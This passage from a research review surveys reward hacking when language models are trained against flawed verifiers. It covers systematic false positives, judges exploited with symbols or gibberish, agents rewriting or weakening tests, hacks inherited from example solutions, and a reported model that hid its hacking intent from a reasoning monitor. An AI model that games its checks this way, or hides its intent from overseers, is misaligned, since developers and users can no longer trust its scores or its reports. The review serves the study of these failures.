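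They then introduced three kinds of error into the correct verifier. For random errors, the verifier flipped a fixed share of its verdicts on right or wrong answers. For systematic false negatives, it rejected right answers that used a common piece of formula formatting. For systematic false positives, it accepted any number close enough to the right one, or any response that contained a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly on the first attempt, rounded to the nearest whole number.

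| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21% | 16% | – |
| Correct verifier | 86% | 94% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84% | 80% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with the formula formatting | 85% | 93% | Delay |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% | Plateau |
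| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 1% | 2% | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues use "delay" for runs that lag behind ideal training but approach the same accuracy. In a "plateau", accuracy rises and then stalls well short of that level, and in a "collapse", it eventually falls. The qualitative pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with OLMo3-32B. Delays can substantially reduce the accuracy reached within a fixed training budget. OLMo3-7B lost about 13 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

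Part of Qwen's rise from 21% to 64% may reflect more consistent responses instead of better arithmetic, because the untrained model already reached 53% when it sampled its words more conservatively.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid the feature that triggered them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, the policy would have nothing to learn from in that subject.

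When the verifier's false positives were systematic, the policy shifted towards responses that the verifier wrongly accepted. With a verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response in a group then received the same reward, so the learning signal disappeared.

### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

The words "Certainly" and "python" earned the same reward, but they led to different behavior. The policy opened with "Certainly" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Rewarding "python" reinforced the whole habit that came with the word, which was to write code the policy could not run and invent the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, the invented output was −33.054.

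Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would have assigned to the responses containing it. It measures whether the habit around the trigger tends to accompany correct responses. In a group with two right and two wrong responses, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears only in the right responses has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears in one right and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.

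To see how it relates to the outcome, they took three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5–15% of its responses. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. The outcome depended on conditional advantage and on how often the phrase appeared at the start:

- Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses with a conditional advantage of −0.13, and the model ended up repeating the prompt, with an accuracy of 0.02.
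- Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded away. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and accuracy reached 0.89.
- Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were frequent or not, and accuracy stalled. "To the result" ended at 0.68 and "add the first" at 0.72.

A rare, unhelpful phrase can disappear because correct answers also earn the full reward, and the policy may learn to produce them before it samples the phrase often enough to adopt it. Each phrase had only one training run, and 18 runs hit a time limit before the planned 300 steps, so the pattern across phrases is better evidence than any single result.

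### Why the first error rate predicts little

Training with a verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3 points. Training with the "python" verifier destroyed Qwen's accuracy, even though that verifier's false-positive rate was very low at the start. Systematic errors change what the policy writes, so a false-positive rate measured before training soon stops applying.

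Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, keeping only numbers that were too high or only those too low. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so it would look better in any audit. But training with it went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy to err in one direction.

J fails in the same way. The "python" verifier accepted every right answer, so its true-positive rate was 1 and J could never fall below 0, yet accuracy collapsed. The rule that a positive J guarantees learning assumes that all wrong responses have the same chance of passing. In the three-response example, the probabilities were 0.1 for the correct response, 0.7 for the false positive and 0.2 for the rejected one, so J was 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22, but the correct response was losing probability. J does help explain the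 plateaus. Once nearly every response contains the trigger, right and wrong answers pass about equally often, so J is close to 0 and learning stops.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the same verifier did not harm it. But when the verifier accepted near misses, that model's accuracy fell at most settings, whereas the base models had only stalled. Egashira and colleagues suspect that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve. A developer who tests a verifier on one model could easily misjudge its effect on another.

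### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using explanations, which are harder to grade than sums. The explanations concern authorisation policies, programs that allow or block an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the tool and the target domain. The trained model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all to find which sets of features are enough to determine the decision. The exact score rewards a model for citing the features that mattered and no others.

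The researchers then degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every response, without affecting training. The model began with a true score of 0.731 on policies it had not seen. Ranges in the table cover two training runs, and single figures come from one.

| Verifier during training | True score afterwards |
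|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838–0.905 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.639–0.667 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.648–0.678 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.806–0.844 |
| Applies an outdated policy that lacks one rule | 0.840–0.875 |
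| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 |

Citing all ten features is always enough to fix the decision, so a verifier that checks only for sufficiency can't penalise citing unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite more features, in one case eight when three were enough. Its verifier reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only for missing features could be exploited in the same way. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every response the maximum score, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal. The outdated policy and the merged features did little harm because they gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly.

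The misread-citation result suggests that random errors can do more than slow learning, since the model ended below its starting score. These errors are random for each feature, but their effect on the final score depends on the response. A 15% chance of error on each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, and an accurate explanation's score can fall further than a poor one's. J does not cover this case because it describes random flips of a pass-or-fail verdict.

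Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure before training, which Egashira and colleagues could not do from error rates. They wrote test explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The sufficiency check did so 20.8% of the time, and the check on the decision alone was no better than chance. The two findings are compatible because the test explanations included behaviour that the model had not yet adopted. Arunkumar and colleagues were less successful at predicting the size of the damage. When they repeated the training with different software and models, the sufficiency check did harm in all ten runs, but the loss relative to exact rewards ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

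### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A developer might have a correct verifier that takes too many resources to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by alternating the broken verifier with the correct one. Where the broken verifier alone had produced a plateau, using the correct one for one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

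In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The broken verifier then accepted nearly everything and gave no useful signal, so any further learning came from the correct verifier. This could mislead a developer who looks only for the trigger, since its presence no longer shows that the answer is wrong.

### How reliable an error must be before the policy exploits it

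Random and systematic errors are two ends of a range, and Egashira and colleagues tested points in between. They changed the "python" verifier so that it accepted only some of the wrong responses containing the word. When it accepted all of them, training collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. In that setting, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and training was almost as good as with a correct verifier.

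If the word always works, an invented answer earns as much reward as a correct one and takes less skill. If it works half the time, an invented answer earns 0.5 on average and a correct one still earns 1, so the policy gains by learning arithmetic. By trying the word, the policy gets evidence that it is worth less than a right answer, which is the same self-correction that helps the gambler. If the policy can reach a false positive that is rewarded every time, it gets no such evidence, and further training only gives it more practice at producing that false positive.

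## Training against real verifiers compared with training against learned judges

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to their verifiers, so their experiments show how a flaw can affect training, but not how often an ordinary verifier has a flaw that a policy can find. Other researchers have trained policies against verifiers with unintended flaws. Two studies used programs as verifiers and got opposite results. Others used judge models, either alone or after an answer checker.

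### Logic puzzles with a checker that accepts lists

The smallest version of the train puzzle that Helff and colleagues used has two trains. Train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The policy is prompted for a minimal rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". It can instead write "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", and the original verifier accepts this because both trains get the right label.

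In the paired training runs, the gap between the two scores appeared only for the copy of Olmo 3 trained against the original verifier. RLVR alone does not seem to produce the habit of listing labels. The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had also gone through RLVR, never listed labels in 1,000 test puzzles, although it solved only about 12% of them.

Helff and colleagues trained only one copy of the model per verifier, which weakens the comparison. They also used the stricter verifier to measure the results, so the near-zero gap in the second run does not rule out answers that fool both verifiers. For example, an answer that described every eastbound train in full, car by car, without using any names would still pass after the renaming, even though it contained no general rule.

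Helff and colleagues also gave the test puzzles to models that companies had already trained. GPT-5 mini listed labels in 0 of 1,000 answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). Most of these answers were to the hardest 250 puzzles, which the table covers. The last column gives the hacked share, here the number of listed answers divided by the number of answers the original verifier would accept.

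| Model | Solved with a real rule | Answers that listed labels | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |

Helff and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 mini spent some of its extra effort on finding shortcuts, but the extra effort also raised the share of real solutions from 8% to 44%. The largest model almost never listed labels, while the smallest did so on most of the hardest puzzles. This fits their view that models fall back on listing when they cannot solve a puzzle. In some answers, the list was disguised as a general rule. GPT-5 once wrote a rule with the correct syntax whose conditions were the names of individual cars, so it applied only to the trains in the prompt.

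The comparison between families of models is much weaker evidence than the training runs. None of the GPT-4 models or Mistral's Ministral models listed any labels, and Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the families differ in many other ways. Only about half of the Ministral answers had valid syntax, and an answer that the verifier cannot parse cannot pass as a shortcut. Both Olmo 3 models went through RLVR but showed no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had a longer RLVR stage, produced 13. All of the results come from puzzles about trains, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to other kinds of reasoning.

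### Unit tests that accept some wrong programs

Zhang found almost no harm from training against the original MBPP tests, a program verifier that also accepted wrong answers. Before any data existed, Zhang preregistered the main analysis and the size of loss that would count as harm.

Zhang trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO for 400 steps on 250 problems. A program earned the reward by passing the original tests in five runs, and by passing the much larger set of extra tests in five matched runs. Zhang then scored every trained model on 292 unseen problems using only extra tests.

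The runs trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more training reward than the runs trained on the extra tests. On the unseen problems they scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Zhang had defined a loss of 1.5 points as harmful. If anything, the evaluation favoured the runs trained on the extra tests, because it used the same kind of tests.

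The leak had only a small gain to reduce, though, because training raised accuracy on the unseen MBPP problems by just 2.3 to 2.9 points, whichever tests determined the reward. Zhang puts the largest plausible loss from the leaky tests at 0.75 points, which would be a sizeable part of that gain.

The extra reward does not seem to come from anything the policy learned. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within chance. Lenient tests accept more programs from the start, which alone would account for most of the difference in reward. Zhang also sampled programs from untrained models on 11 problems where false positives kept recurring. On nine of them, the problem's typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted programs before training as after.

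In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so the update made only false positives more likely. Zhang then trained two other models, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, in longer runs of 800 steps with three seeds each. The share of such groups did not rise in any of them. This result is firm for DeepSeek-Coder, where a rise of about 0.4 percentage points per 100 steps would have been detectable. It is less certain for Llama, where a total rise of four percentage points would have gone undetected more often than not.

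### Why the two program verifiers had such different effects

On the train puzzles, a policy can pass every time by listing the labels. The gaps in the MBPP tests differ from problem to problem, so no single trick works on all of them. For example, a program that mishandles negative numbers may pass on one problem and fail on the next. Li and colleagues found the same contrast in their multiplication experiment, where training reduced the share of hacked answers when each problem had its own accepted mistake, but not when all the problems shared one.

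The formula from Moya and colleagues suggests a further reason. The hacked share can change only if the weight changes that favour false positives differ from those that favour correct responses. A wrong MBPP program is usually a genuine attempt with a bug, so training that makes correct programs more likely probably makes the buggy one more likely too, leaving the share roughly unchanged. Listing labels and finding a rule are different activities, so training can strengthen one without the other and change the share.

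The models also differed in how often they could earn reward by solving the task. More than half of the Qwen model's programs passed the original MBPP tests, whereas the released Olmo 3 solved only about one puzzle in eight. A policy that rarely solves its task earns a larger share of its reward from any shortcut it finds.

The effect of model strength is harder to assess. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and Olmo 3 had 7 billion, so perhaps Zhang's were too weak to find exploits. But a weaker model also has more reason to use a shortcut, and GPT-5 nano listed labels far more often than GPT-5 did.

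The length of training explains little by itself, since the gap in the puzzle runs opened around step 250 and Zhang trained for 400 steps. But a step on 64 large GPUs may use far more data than a step in Zhang's runs, and Olmo 3.1 took shortcuts after extended RLVR, which suggests that longer training can matter. Zhang limits the claims to small models and short problems.

The single reusable trick seems the most likely explanation, because the controlled multiplication experiment supports it. But the two studies differ in task, model, scale and supply of honest reward. Training one of Zhang's models on the train puzzles would show whether it finds the list, and would separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

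### An answer checker with and without a judge behind it

Neither study used a learned verifier for the reward. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, and varied only the verifier. One run used a rule-based answer checker alone. In three others, a judge model re-examined every answer the rules had rejected. The judge could not overturn an acceptance, so it could change the outcome only by accepting right answers the rules had missed or by letting in wrong ones. To approximate the intended reward, GPT-4o graded each saved checkpoint's answers to 1,000 training problems.

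Training with the rules alone raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.8% to 55.1%. Adding a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the judge raised it to 58.3%, and adding a judge that other researchers had trained for verification gave 57.8%. In both runs with a judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades.

The remaining judge was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to verify answers. Training with it reached 58.1% at the best checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's grades, and accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with a long stretch of gibberish. The rules reject both, so all the reward for these answers came from the judge.

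Fine-tuning had improved this judge by the usual measures. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the answers made of empty symbols, up from 23.6% before fine-tuning, but only 10.6% of the gibberish, down from 20.8%. A developer could not have clearly predicted from these tests which of the two judges the policy would exploit.

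Whether a policy finds a way to exploit its judge may depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that trained a policy on mathematics against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Huang and colleagues report one run per judge, so the two judges that survived may have done so by chance.

The type of judge could matter too. The judges in these runs write out their reasoning before the verdict, and some manipulative answers work by interfering with that reasoning. Two judges from the xVerify family, which give a verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any of the six main attack categories. Gupta and Joshi, who cite a later version of the study, list the direct-verdict judge as one the policy did not hack.

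The rules also rejected some right answers. Gupta and Joshi report a training run that reached 51.8% accuracy with a rule-based checker and 54.5% when a small model corrected the checker's false negatives, a gain close to what Huang and colleagues found. On mathematics, then, using rules alone lowers accuracy by two or three points. Adding a judge can recover those points, but it destroyed the policy in one of three runs.

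### A weak judge, a strong judge and the same rubric

Many tasks have no answer key that a rule-based verifier could use. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a learned judge credits. If a rubric has four criteria worth 3, 3, 2 and 2 points and the judge credits the first three, the reward is 0.8.

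The policy, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, trained twice in each subject, medicine and science, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models, which had no effect on training, served as the reference for both judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% in both.

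To separate real improvement from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 iterations earlier. They measured the fraction of these new credits that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this fraction rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge also misled larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, in much the same way.

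A rising fraction does not by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more, because if real improvement slows, the judge's mistakes will make up more of the new credits even if their number stays the same. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives firmer evidence of harm. On it, the policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on the strong judge improved to the end. Gao and colleagues recorded the same rise and fall with frozen reward models.

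The policy did not find a trick like the curly bracket. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause and found three causes of similar size:

- The judge accepted part of a criterion that asked for several things, such as a drug without its dose.
- It credited a claim that the response had only implied.
- It accepted something on the right topic that did not match the precise claim.

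The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. Training produced more of the errors the judge had made from the start. Zhang also found mistakes that predated training, but in that study their share did not grow.

The strong judge still did not guarantee better answers. For the medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. When given the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

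A likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight goes to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to checking that claims are true or that something unwanted is absent. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, and its answers became longer and included more incorrect claims. The rubrics are misspecified, so a judge that applies them more accurately cannot fix the problem. A better judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, assessed without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

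HealthBench could not have revealed the problem with the rubrics, because 76% of its weight also goes to content that a response should include. The verdicts without a rubric also have limits, because they come from language models that may share the judges' blind spots and because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of subject and judge only once.

### Judges that score part of a task, and models that score steps

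A developer can limit a judge's role by letting a program check whatever it can. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a verifier for agents that operate simulated phone apps. The verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference list. A program checks exact details such as identifiers, and a language model judges free text. In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of the attempts that this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone.

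When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the language model judging them accepted them. This happened on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts, so the reward depended almost entirely on the language model's judgment. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped the exploit. The paper gives no figures or control run for this episode, so it shows that the exploit occurred but not how much it affected training.

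Process reward models are another kind of learned verifier, and they score each step of a solution for how sound it looks. Gupta and Joshi report that when Agrawal and colleagues used such models to score whole responses, policies hacked them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment in the review, 43% of the reward a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, which suggests that the reward model had been rewarding the wording more than the logic.

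### Which differences hold within one study

The four studies with matched training runs differ in almost everything except the basic method.

| Study | Verifiers compared | Policy | Runs per verifier | Check on the training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Program, stricter program | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 1 | The stricter program |
| Zhang | Original tests, extra tests | Three models of 1–1.5 billion | 5 (main runs) | Extra tests on unseen problems |
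| Huang and colleagues | Rules, rules plus a judge | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | GPT-4o and benchmarks |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak judge, strong judge | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | Three leading models |

Only Huang and colleagues compared a program with a learned judge on the same policy and problems. Their results support the claim that a learned judge can add false positives that a policy will exploit, where the rule-based program had almost none. The results do not show that judges are worse in general, since two of the three judges improved training and showed no sign of hacking.

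The broader claim that programs are safer than learned judges rests on comparisons between studies. The weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made a growing share of mistakes and Zhang's tests did not, but this difference may not come from the verifiers, because the policies, tasks and measures also differ. The train puzzles do not fit the pattern, since their verifier was a program and the gap still grew throughout the second half of training. The sizes of the effects are not comparable either, because a gap of 3.5 reward points out of 10, an extra 8.37 points of training reward and a 65% rate of wrong new credits measure three different things.

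The studies also cover few kinds of policy. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. This matters because the review also describes Qwen models that learned to hack a verifier under conditions where a Llama model of similar size mostly did not.

Judges are still plausibly riskier than answer checkers on tasks that have an answer key. An answer checker compares one extracted value with the key, so very few wrong responses can pass. A judge reads the whole response, and any odd string in it might make the judge accept a wrong answer. A string that works on one prompt will probably work on many, so the policy can reuse it. The train verifier was a program but had the same weakness, because it accepted a list of labels on every puzzle. The MBPP tests accepted many wrong programs, but no single wrong program would pass across problems.

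On this account, a developer should worry most about a verifier, whether a program or a model, that accepts the same kind of wrong response on every prompt. Researchers could test this directly by training the same policy on the same problems against a program and a judge that start with equal false-positive rates. They would do this once with a flaw that can be exploited on every problem and once with flaws specific to each problem. Each condition would need many runs, because half of the ten runs against one judge collapsed.

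## When the policy can alter the verifier

The policies described so far could earn an undeserved reward only through the answer they wrote, such as a list of labels for the trains. An agent that works on files may also be able to change the check itself. If the folder for the list problem contains both the policy's program and the tests, and the policy can edit both, it can pass by correcting the program or by weakening the tests. Gupta and Joshi treat this access as a separate source of error, alongside wrong answer keys, faulty answer extraction and flaws in the checker.

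The comparison with a gambler assumes that the gambler cannot change the machine's odds. If the gambler could open the machine and reset them, a large payout would show only that someone had done so. Similarly, when a policy has weakened the tests, its score reflects the folder it left behind, including those tests, and is weak evidence of how well the program works.

The problem still has the form of a bandit if every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files. Weakening the tests is then one more arm, and a learner that tries it will correctly find that it earns a reward of 1 every time. But that reward is unrelated to the arm's true value, so trying it again won't correct the learner's preference for it. The arm is also available on every problem, however hard, which makes it an extreme case of the reusable trick. If changes to the files carry over between attempts, the problem is no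 longer a bandit, because one attempt affects the rewards of later ones.

### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a formal definition. Their agent moves between states, which are situations it can be in, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes only

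$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(R(s)\big)$$

where C is a corruption function that can change the reward differently in each state. Where the channel works, C leaves the reward alone. One of their examples is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race, so its observed reward in the loop was high and its true reward was 0. A folder with weakened tests is a state of the same kind.

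In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues point out that it therefore never gets evidence that a state's reward is inflated.

They prove that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well in general. For any environment, there is an opposite one in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way, and any reward it gains in one it misses in the other. Any agent's worst-case loss relative to one that knows the true rewards is therefore at least half the largest loss possible. Moya and colleagues used a similar swap to show that false positives cannot be detected from a training record.

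An agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the available reward even under milder conditions. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are common. When the corrupt states could be any of 100, the agent's worst-case loss still approaches 0.99 per step, where the maximum is 1. The same holds for an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

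Learning about a state from other states does help. When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, because a majority of those must be right. For example, a robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

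Without such a second view, an agent can limit the damage by choosing less greedily. In a small simulated grid, Everitt and colleagues placed one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and four good tiles worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Agents that picked at random among the tiles with high observed rewards averaged a true reward of about 0.67 to 0.77, though individual runs varied widely. This protection depends on few of the high-scoring options being corrupt, which is no longer true once a policy tampers with most of its tasks.

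Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function never changes. They leave open what happens when the agent's actions can alter it.

### An arithmetic game with editable tests

To study tampering in training, researchers need a task where the verifier's score can differ from the intended reward and both are easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives two files, one stating the problem with a blank for the answer and one containing the test, and it can change both. The verifier reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is never used in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as hacking if it earns the verifier reward but not the true reward.

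Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 code model, learned to hack. The other six improved at the actual game, although they had the same loophole throughout. Access to the verifier was therefore not enough to produce hacking within this amount of training.

The 3-billion-parameter model hacked in about 60% of its final responses by changing the problem so that the target matched a sum it could already do. It never modified the test file.

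### Hacking inherited from example solutions

Developers often train a model on a stronger model's worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained, or roughly 187, were hacks. Nobody had prompted o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did so when it could not find a solution. The filter could not remove the hacks because it used the same test they had defeated.

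Khalifa and colleagues trained the six models that had not hacked on these examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. All six began with hacking rates near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began exploiting the tests within about 100 steps and peaked at 80–90%, while their true reward collapsed. In a final evaluation that always took the most probable next word, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain Llama's resistance but did not test this.

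The strongest evidence that the examples caused the hacking comes from a run that removed the hacked ones and changed nothing else. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly hacked at all, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition tested. The hacked examples also influenced how the model hacked. With them, Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the test, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered hacking by itself always changed the problem.

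In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. More hacks led to earlier hacking in all three models. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three proportions, though more slowly at 5%, while Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% at 5%. They attribute the effect to the proportion of hacks, but the number of hacks rose along with the proportion. The earlier run supports their explanation better, because Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after 100 hacks among 2,000 examples than after about 187 among 15,599, but the smaller set also contained far fewer honest examples.

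The habit also spread to tasks with a different loophole, where the policies exploited the tests through their answers alone instead of altering files as they had practised. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models HumanEval problems, showing up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A monitoring model looked for solutions that copied the visible answers instead of computing them, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for the coding model.

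A reward that keeps changing during training can reverse such a habit. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a policy on Countdown-Code using a second network that learned to tell example solutions from the policy's own. About 10% of the examples were hacks. Hacking rose around step 30 and then fell back to nearly zero. The proposed explanation is that once the policy hacked often, the network came to associate hacking with the policy, which lowered the reward for it. A fixed verifier lacks this kind of self-correction, which depends on most of the examples being honest. The researchers do not claim that it will always prevent hacking.

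### Hacking that fails, stops and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a harder task, medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. They trained Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B, and gave both models permission to rewrite the code that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Both models date from before RLVR became a standard stage of training, so they were unlikely to have learned from it to rewrite tests.

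Training went through the same three stages in all five runs of each model:

- For about the first 10 steps, many responses replaced the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the replacements still checked something and the policy's own program could not pass them.
- Until about step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, it went back to replacing the tests, now with ones that checked nothing, and this soon dominated training.

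The retreat in the middle is an example of the gambler's self-correction. The policy overrated a strategy at first, tried it, received little reward and moved away from it. But this process only discouraged the versions that failed, and when the policy sampled one that always passed, the same process made it more likely.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because solving problems honestly earned so little reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. They then limited the number of correct responses that could influence the update to between 10 and 50 per step of 256 responses. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

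GRPO's formula suggests why. If one response in a group of sixteen passes by replacing the tests and the other fifteen fail honestly, the hacked response gets an advantage of +3.87 and every honest one gets a negative advantage. If seven honest responses also pass, all eight passing responses get only +1. An occasional hack therefore has the greatest influence on the hardest problems. This fits the results on the train puzzles, where models listed labels far more often on the harder half.

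### Reports from larger models

Companies train their largest models in private, on tasks whose true reward takes a lot of work to judge, so outside researchers can't repeat those runs as they can Countdown-Code. Published accounts still describe the same behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Helff and colleagues cite that report and OpenAI research as sources on agents that altered tests or scoring code, or stopped a program early, to pass without a correct solution.

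Khalifa and colleagues summarise OpenAI research on a reasoning model that had access to both the program and its tests. The model first learned obvious hacks. Later it still hacked at a high rate but hid its intent in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss this kind of hacking.

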